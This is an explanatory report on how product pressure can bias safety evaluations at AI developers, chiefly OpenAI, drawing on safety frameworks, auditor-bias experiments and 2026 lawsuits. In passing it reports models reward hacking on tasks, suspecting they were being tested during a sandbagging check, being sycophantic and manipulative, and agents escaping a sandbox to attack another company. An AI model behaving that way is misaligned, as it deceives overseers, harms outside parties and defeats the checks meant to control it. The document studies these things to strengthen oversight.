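# Independent evaluators and the conflict between product and safety roles at AI developers

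## The two duties of a safety evaluator at an AI company

A safety evaluation tests what harmful things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, run these evaluations on their own models. They weigh the results in the release decision, which is whether to deploy a model to the public or within the company. The evaluators therefore work for the company that wants to sell the model, and some of them helped build it. They owe their employer a good product on time, and they owe both their employer and the people the model could harm an accurate report of any danger. The same work usually serves both duties, but occasionally someone has to make a decision that cannot satisfy both.

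### From training to release

A research team first trains a model on a vast body of text and code, then uses further rounds of training to shape how it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses requests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 overview by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes three stages: research, during which the model stays inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, under close monitoring; and external deployment.

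Evaluators can test at any of these stages. They usually give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying or straying from the assigned task. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix the problems they find, and test again before deciding whether to release the model.

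Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise may lack the skill, or may only have lacked the right tools and prompts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, they treat the score as a lower bound on what a determined user might extract.

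OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of several developers' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists features they share, including full elicitation of model capabilities, a timetable for tests, internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development. The details differ considerably between developers, so what follows describes only OpenAI's procedure.

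OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Before deployment, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean human experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or outside testers. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or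 stronger safeguards.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, has no power to "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

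The public learns about safety evaluations mainly from the system card, a report that the developer publishes alongside a new model. NPR found that system cards often give little detail on how the developer reached its results. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property.

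These rules date from April 2025. When OpenAI issued a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it still described the rules as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was rewriting them, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Where one person holds both roles

This procedure doesn't require a different person at each step. A researcher who spent months training a model to write better code may also write the test of whether it can break into a network. One practical reason for this overlap is that, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, drawing out a model's abilities can take repeated attempts tailored to that model. Much of the necessary expertise and data is also inside the companies. The person who best knows where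 to probe is therefore quite likely to be evaluating a model they trained.

Product and safety roles can also overlap through a reporting line. Suppose a safety lead has no product duties but reports to the executive responsible for the launch, who sets her budget and judges her performance. She can write whatever she likes in her report, but the manager who reads it has promised the launch. At OpenAI, the leaders of research on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, the company said when it disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). However many managers are above Jain, her reporting line ends with the chief executive, who decides on releases and appoints the group that advises on them.

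AI companies also commonly give staff shares or options, so a tester may gain financially from a successful launch of the product she is testing and lose from a long delay. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts added to this pressure with clauses that let the company revoke stock options it had already granted and required employees to stay silent. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the removal of those clauses as a way to make it easier for staff to raise concerns.

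### Conflict of obligation, conflict of interest and independence

The tester with shares and the researcher with two jobs have different problems, and medicine has useful names for them. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on medical research and practice, defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional is there to protect, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate until they start to outweigh the primary one. A tester at an AI company has a conflict of interest when she must judge whether a borderline score counts as "dangerous" and her shares will rise in value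 if she decides that it doesn't.

A conflict of obligation arises when someone has two duties that call for different actions and can perform only one of them. The National Academies committee gave the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. The doctor owes the patient confidentiality and owes other people protection from infection. Suppose an engineer's manager has made her responsible both for delivering a model on Friday and for reporting any sign that it can help to make a weapon. On Thursday a test comes back unclear, and a proper answer would take two more weeks, so she cannot settle the question and still deliver on Friday.

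The engineer may have no shares, a fixed salary and a signed contract for her next job in another industry. She gains nothing from either choice, but she still has two duties that she accepted in good faith. An honest person can therefore face a conflict of obligation without a conflict of interest, and a company would not resolve her conflict by taking away every tester's shares.

When the danger to the public is clear, it seems to outrank a delivery date, and the engineer has only one real duty and a temptation to neglect it. Her case is hard because she doesn't yet know whether there is a danger, and because colleagues can sincerely tell her that withholding a useful model for two weeks also deprives people of something. The committee recognizes a conflict of obligation by the fact that nobody can say in advance which duty should win. A launch date seems to create that kind of conflict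 only while the evidence is unclear, as it often is in this field.

*Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (Davis and Johnston, 2009) explains that lawyers use "conflict of interest" for both situations. The term covers representing both sides in one lawsuit, although the lawyer's problem there is that two clients have equal claims. According to the same survey, lawyers run into such conflicts all the time, and the profession censures only those who carry on without dealing with them. The National Academies committee likewise treated a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it. It chose not to inquire into motives because outsiders can rarely establish them, and a thorough attempt would be intrusive and time-consuming.

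At the time of Davis and Johnston's survey, the American accountants' professional code referred to threats to "independence" and "objectivity" and did not use the phrase "conflict of interest". For an evaluator, independence means freedom to choose the methods (technical), to set the scope and schedule (managerial) and to work without the assessed party's money (financial). An evaluator can have some of these freedoms and lack others. For example, an outside laboratory may design its own biology tests, which gives it technical independence, while the developer pays for the work and decides when the laboratory gets the model and for how many days.

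### When the duties agree and when they part

Many people who build AI models would say that this exaggerates the problem, and they have a good case. A model that lies to customers or deletes their files is a bad product. Testers who sit next to the trainers hear about problems early, when they are easy to fix, and can see training data and unreleased versions that an outsider might never see. NTIA accepted much of this in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability. It judged that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones, and that pressure to open them to outside scrutiny could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. On this view, moving safety staff away from the product would make both the tests and the product worse.

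The argument is strongest for harms to the customer, who can complain or leave. It is weaker when a model helps someone attack a hospital, because the paying user may be satisfied. NTIA also concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough on its own, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

Even when the two duties normally agree, a deadline can bring them into conflict, because more testing takes time that a launch team lacks. In its framework, OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests that can keep up, with occasional slower "deep dives" to check them. It also asked the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is reasonable, but it makes the group that is supposed to represent safety responsible for both duties.

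An ambiguous result is harder still, because a person can favour either duty without saying anything false. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. That falls well short of finding that Astra had the ability, and a team under pressure could have read the same tests as showing that nobody had demonstrated it. OpenAI took the cautious reading and published it, so the commercial duty doesn't always take priority.

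Safeguards can be expensive too. By Constantin's account, the new monitoring OpenAI introduced that month added about 20% in computing overhead. Someone has to decide whether the risk justifies that overhead, and a tester who reports a high risk is in effect asking colleagues to accept it.

### Who else could do the checking

The mildest remedy is to have the model reviewed by an employee who took no part in building it. NTIA's list of things an auditor should look for includes review by a "sufficiently empowered decisionmaker" who is not directly involved in the system's development or operation. Such a reviewer isn't defending their own work, but is still paid by the developer.

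An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices. It has its own staff and management, though Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to please them. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator that has access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually works on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk with the engineers.

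An auditor checks a developer's conduct against stated criteria and gives a formal opinion. This requires a standard to audit against, and in 2024 NTIA could not point to any consensus standards for AI. An evaluator has a wider scope and can investigate whatever seems worrying. A safety consultant is an outside expert the developer hires for advice. The consultant owes the report to the client, who may set it aside, and the public has no right to see it.

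An organisation can be partly an evaluator and partly a consultant. According to ITPro, Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models during training, and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. It is useful to know who chose the questions in any such arrangement, who pays, and who can read the findings.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

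In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The harm came from models still being tested, whereas the release decision had until then looked like the moment of danger. In September Anthropic, a rival developer, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. When OpenAI announced its terms in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found them narrower than Altman's promise. California sued OpenAI around the same time, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a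 culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro.

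## How product pressure can enter a safety evaluation

A launch date can change the result of a safety evaluation even if no tester falsifies anything. A single test involves many judgement calls, and when time is short, the quicker option is often the one that makes the model look less dangerous.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network without human help. Under its safety framework, the model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. This example is invented, but real testers have to make the same choices.

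### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

The testers first decide what kind of attacker they are worried about. An amateur might need the model to explain every step, while a professional might only want it to speed up one of them. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, testers should work out a specific path from an ability, such as certain kinds of coding, to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A team in a hurry will probably test the threats it already has tasks for and put off any that would require a new expert.

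*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't establish how often this happens. The paper also argues that even a well-meaning team might miss a threat because internal red teams, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are mostly adult technical professionals. They may spot a manipulative prompt at once but not think about how the same conversation would look to a child.

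Testers can't let the model attack a real hospital, so they give it stand-in tasks. The AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden item in a target computer system and a program can score the result automatically. More realistic, open-ended tasks take longer to write and grade, so testers on a deadline are more likely to use the short exercises. These can mislead, since a model might be good at puzzles and bad at real intrusions, or the reverse.

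Faulty tasks are more likely to make the model look safe than dangerous. If a file is missing, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer, the model fails the task however capable it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such faults as common enough to be a standard risk. Suppose 10 of the 100 hacking tasks are impossible. A model that solves half of the other 90 scores 45%, and the team reports it as below the threshold. Finding and repairing the bad tasks might take several days, and nobody responsible for the launch has much reason to ask for it.

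### Eliciting ability and deciding when to stop

A deadline can reverse a safety evaluation's conclusion even when the testers report every number accurately. For example, testers might try different prompts for a week and find that the model completes 38% of the tasks, then spend three more weeks building better tools for it and find that it completes 55%. If the threshold lies between those scores and the deadline falls after the first week, they can truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold, and the company can release it. If they have all four weeks, they must report that the model crossed it.

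A gain of that size is plausible. OpenAI's playbook cites AI Security Institute tests in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Performance also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant details.

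The harness can also change how safely a model appears to behave. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus model scored 24.7 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, when it ran in a harness that destroyed some of the content it needed. On a test of dangerous abilities, a harness that lowers the score makes the model look safer, so a developer in a hurry has less reason to fix it.

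Stopping early also biases the result downward, because further attempts can raise the testers' best score but can't lower it. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 38% runs from about 28% to 48%, which excludes the threshold. But that interval accounts only for luck in the sample of tasks, not for the tools that nobody had time to build, so the one-week result looks more certain than it is.

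The launch team can fairly reply that the testers may have spent those three weeks fitting their tools to these particular tasks, in which case 55% overstates what the model could do elsewhere. The AI Security Institute guards against this by developing its tools on one set of tasks and running the final test on another. Testing also has no natural stopping point, because another month might raise the score again, and few companies could keep testing until nobody had any ideas left.

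The institute compromises by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and the report. Worrying or surprising results lead to one to two weeks of more manual work, then, if necessary, several weeks of testing by experts. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. A quick test that misses a danger may also stop anyone from running the slower test that would have found it. In the invented case, a manager could look at the 38% and see no reason to pay for the next tier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also give outside testers very short deadlines.

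One partial solution is to agree on a stopping rule before anyone has seen a score. For example, the team might continue testing until another week of work adds less than two percentage points to the score. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but the launch date would no longer determine when the testers stop.

### Reading the score and wording the report

Suppose the testers get their four weeks and the score of 55%. When they read the logs, they find that in eight of the 55 successes the model came across a file containing the answer and didn't break into anything. If they count those eight as failures, the score falls to 47%. If they discard the eight tasks as faulty, the model has solved 47 out of 92, or 51%. They could close the loophole and rerun the tasks, but that would take more time, and a team under pressure can defend the 47% figure without doing so.

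Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score through a shortcut that the test's designers didn't intend. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and when METR excluded them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that reports explain which successes the testers disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

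A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that a high score might block its deployment. It still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. A tester could truthfully open the summary with either finding.

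The comparison with the threshold leaves room for judgement too. With 100 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below a 50% threshold. People who want to launch and people who want to wait can both cite this result, because they disagree about which claim needs proof. If a company releases a model unless a test demonstrates danger, a short, inconclusive test helps the launch. If it holds the model back until it can rule out the danger, the same test delays the launch, and the product team has a reason to want more testing. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra in August. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results count as above a threshold, so that nobody can choose the rule after seeing the score, but it describes this as a long-term goal.

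Finally, product pressure can affect how the results are reported. After the first week, it would be accurate to write either "The model did not reach the threshold" or "The model solved 38% of the tasks after one week of prompting, without specialised tools, and we don't know how much further it could improve." An executive might approve a launch after reading the first sentence but ask for more testing after reading the second. OpenAI's playbook favours the second kind of sentence, asking testers to state the budget and the harness and to make clear when the score was still rising.

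*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other ways a report can mislead even when its data are genuine. Researchers may omit the prompts they used, report only favourable outcomes, or present an analysis they thought of afterwards as if they had planned it. They can limit this by pre-registering the study, that is, recording its design and planned analysis before collecting data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* was pre-registered partly because the builder of its test apparatus was also one of its subjects. The study still found a mismatch between the apparatus and one of the other models, and it treats a result that favoured Opus as only a hypothesis until someone else confirms it. Pre-registration works well for tasks, scoring rules and thresholds, but helps less with elicitation because researchers can't record in advance the ideas they will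 have during the study.

### Why a tester might not ask for more time

Someone on the team could ask for the extra three weeks. A small model, which is only an illustration, helps to explain why she might not. Suppose she considers only her own interests and asks for a delay only if

p × q × H > D

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the AI model is dangerous, and q is the chance that someone later traces a missed danger to her. H is the harm to her if that happens, and D is the harm to her, such as a bad performance review, if she causes a delay. H and D use the same arbitrary units.

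If p is 0.05, q is 0.2 and H is 100, the left side is 1. She keeps quiet if D is 5 and asks for the delay if D is 0.5. To speak up, she would need to believe the chance of danger was above 25% when D is 5, but only above 2.5% when D is 0.5.

| Situation | p | q | H | D | p × q × H | Asks for a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Greater independence | 0.05 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
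| Publication | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Better access, worrying evidence | 0.30 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Better access, reassuring evidence | 0.01 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0.2 | No |
| Publication and some independence | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Independence lowers D, because a tester has less to lose when the manager responsible for the launch doesn't control her pay or her next job. Publication raises q, since outsiders can compare her report with what the AI model later does. With these numbers, publication isn't enough by itself, because the left side would only equal D even if q were 1. Access to training data, logs and earlier versions of the model improves her estimate of p. That can rightly make a delay more or less likely, since the evidence is sometimes reassuring.

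The formula doesn't include harm to the public, so a disaster matters to this tester only through its consequences for her. That is a bleak assumption, and unfair to the many people who take safety jobs because they worry about disasters. A tester who weighs harm to others as if it were harm to herself will ask for a delay sooner.

Other people may wait even longer than the formula suggests. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) discusses accountants who must choose between a certain loss now, such as an angry client, and an uncertain but more severe penalty later. It cites research in which people facing such a choice tend to risk the later penalty. An accounting firm has a reputation to protect, but an individual auditor's career may depend on keeping one client happy. Similarly, an AI company could lose far more from a disaster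 than from a three-week delay, while the tester mainly notices the delay.

### Experiments on biased judgement

The formula assumes that the tester first estimates p honestly and then decides what to do. In their 2006 theoretical paper, prompted by Enron and other accounting scandals, Moore and colleagues argued that self-interest usually affects the estimate itself, and they thought deliberate corruption was much rarer. People accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, generally without noticing. Suppose D is 0.5 and the tester's loyalties lead her to estimate p at 0.02 when an impartial person would say 0.05. The left side falls to 0.4, so she no longer asks for a delay, and she sincerely believes she weighed the evidence fairly.

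The same paper suggests that such lapses grow in small steps. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year and then finds it awkward to object the next year, when the client goes a little further. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen's auditors came to approve Enron's accounts. By the same logic, a tester who accepted one week of testing for the last AI model would have to explain why this one needs four.

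Three of them later looked for the bias in experiments. In the first, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five short accounting cases to which the rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor. Everyone had to say whether the company's accounts complied with the same accounting rules. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor (p = .037, where p measures statistical significance and is not the p in the formula).

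That is a modest difference, about one extra approval for every two or three auditors. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. However, none of these auditors had a real client to lose, unlike the pollution auditors in a later field experiment in Gujarat, India. The participants had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, so they had good reason to be careful.

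The 2006 paper had recommended that auditors make their own assessments and not simply approve the client's. The first experiment offers little support for a weak form of this recommendation. Some auditors had to work out their own valuation before they saw the company's, but the order made no significant difference to the bias.

The second experiment separated the effect of loyalty from that of money. The researchers recruited 112 paid volunteers through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side and then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of eight professors had settled on. Even with the bonus, the sellers' agents put the value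 at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents got a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some could hope for future business. The method of payment had no significant effect on their private estimates. In the third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, every agent got the same fixed fee, and the sellers' agents still gave higher values than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Meeting the people they represented made no significant difference. More than half of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right.

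If these results apply to AI companies, a tester without any shares could still become biased because her job includes arguing for the model. But these experiments can't show that large payments are harmless, because the bonuses were only $3, while a grant of shares could be worth enough to buy a house.

Another reason for caution is that the volunteers were mostly in their twenties and played invented roles, with no threat of punishment for fraud. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers may also have kept their private estimates in line with their public advice to seem consistent. The professional auditors are a closer match for AI testers, because they apply a written standard to unclear evidence and know which answer the client would prefer. Carnegie Mellon University reports that doctors and financial planners also showed motivated bias when they judged rules on conflicts of interest.

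An AI tester's situation differs from an auditor's in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. She works for the developer full time, perhaps beside the people who trained the model, which is a much closer tie than one created by a sentence on a questionnaire. A program scores many of her tasks, so her bias can affect the scoring less than the choice of tools or the decision to stop. And if she took the job because she fears dangerous AI, she may lean towards finding danger. These experiments can't show how large the bias is in AI testing, or even establish its direction in a particular team, but they do make it unwise to rely on a tester's own assurance that she is impartial.

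### Whether disclosing the conflict helps

Telling readers about the conflict so that they can allow for it may backfire, as it did in an experiment with 147 undergraduates that Cain describes in his doctoral dissertation. Some students acted as advisers and examined jars of coins closely. Others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and estimated its value with an adviser's help. The jars held $18.16 on average. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about the conflict and $24.16 if a note disclosed it.

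The estimators discounted the advice more after the warning, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4, so their estimates were less accurate. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt it was fair once the estimators had been warned, or because they expected the estimators to discount their advice.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can increase or reduce bias, depending on whether advisers think the norm in that setting is to put clients or themselves first. It typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers. Even when disclosure makes the advice less biased, the reader still has to know how to take the conflict into account. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, ran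 a field experiment in which patients learned about their doctors' ties to industry. They concluded that disclosure was not a panacea for getting patients to take possible bias into account.

AI testing is a young occupation, and it isn't obvious which norm testers would have in mind. The executive who decides on release already knows that the testers work for the company, so disclosure would mostly inform the public. If a system card stated that the testers owned shares in the company, readers would have a reason to distrust the 38% figure but wouldn't know how far to adjust it. They would learn more from a statement that the team stopped after one week and hadn't tried better tools, because another tester could then spend the three extra weeks and see whether the result changes.

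## Evidence of the conflict at AI companies

The experiments on auditors suggest that loyalty to a client can bias judgement, but none of the participants worked at an AI company. Evidence from AI companies is patchier, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the argument. Company documents are good evidence of what a company did but weaker evidence of why. People who testify by name put their reputations at risk, whereas readers of an anonymous report have to trust the journalist's opinion of the source. A court finding is stronger evidence than one side's allegation because someone neutral has heard both sides.

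Almost nothing so far falls into the last category. In 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had strayed from its original mission, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, but whether commercial pressure affected OpenAI's safety tests is a separate question.

### Departures and promised computing power

The best-known testimony comes from Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, an OpenAI team that studied how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total compute. OpenAI closed the team the week he resigned and said it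 was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

Leike was in a position to know how much computing power his team received, and he made the complaint under his own name. Fortune also reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise is therefore fairly well supported. The broken promise is evidence about the company's priorities, but not about any particular test. Superalignment did long-term research, and Leike didn't describe managers changing or ignoring a result. A company could give that research too little computing power and still test its products carefully.

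Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about safety. The number is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because OpenAI reportedly fired two of the eight for allegedly leaking information, and only some of the others publicly said they left over safety. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He also said he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company.

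Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI moved the members of his team to other departments.

Two years later, OpenAI did move resources towards safety, but only after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the change in August. Leike would presumably have welcomed it.

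### Testing against a launch date

In the summer of 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pushed employees to rush the safety tests of GPT-4o, then its newest model, to meet a May launch date. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* quotes one of the Post's sources as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* mentions claims that the tests took only one week and that the launch came just before Google presented new products.

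The source is anonymous, and readers can't tell whether they ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague. A week could be enough for automated tests like the AI Security Institute's, but it would leave no time for slower manual work if a result was worrying. The source's remark about the process is more damaging than the number of days, but neither account identifies a danger that longer tests would have caught.

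Seven lawsuits later claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida's attorney general also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These are still allegations, but the plaintiffs will have direct evidence of the conflict if they can produce the warnings and show that someone overrode them to protect the launch. The seven suits also concern a different harm from the weapons and hacking that OpenAI's framework covers.

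Complaints also tend to give the version of events that helps the plaintiff. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a Californian who blames the company for nearly causing his death, states without qualification that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 "over safety concerns". Transformer describes reporting that the board acted because Altman had allegedly misled its members. Both explanations could be partly true, but the complaint gives only the first.

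In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, mainly from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing wasn't "very fair". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published the following week, gives the newspaper's report some support, because it cites more frequent releases as one reason for automating tests. The release schedule therefore did influence how OpenAI tested. It is harder to say whether the tests became worse, because an automated test can cover in two days what once took a person weeks.

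Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the new version of the framework but pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test models after extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Anyone can check this by comparing the two versions. The omission matters for elicitation because a model with this extra training may show abilities that the ordinary one doesn't.

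Outsiders could also check whether a company had published a safety report. That same April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it wasn't a frontier model, or one of the most advanced. Earlier, it had released a web research tool weeks before publishing the safety report, which called the tool a frontier model. Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available. In these cases, publication lagged behind launch. The companies may have finished testing before launch and left the write-up for later, but outsiders had no way to know.

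### Changes at the head of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team lost two leaders in less than a year. In July 2024 the company reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning, without announcing the change publicly. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He announced the move on LinkedIn.

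A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But an anonymous former senior employee said that, for a time, Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Nobody has shown that either man lost the job because of a test result, and Candela said he wanted to build things again after years in management. But both men went from judging the company's models to helping develop or apply them. An evaluator who expects to make that move needs the goodwill of the product teams whose models she is testing, so the career path can create a conflict of interest even when each job change has an innocent explanation. The argument has continued since the restructuring, including a 2026 dispute over whether the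 team still existed.

### The allegations of 2026

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames the company's culture and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. He makes these claims "on information and belief", which means that he believes them but may not know them first-hand.

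Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If staff saw the signs and carried on because stopping would have slowed the research, they put the product ahead of safety. If nobody noticed, OpenAI had poor monitoring, which can also happen at a lab without a commercial product. Internal messages could show which happened, but Bonta complains that OpenAI has given him little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

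The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is stronger than an ordinary allegation because it is an admission, although the public knows of it only through the company's opponent. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was.

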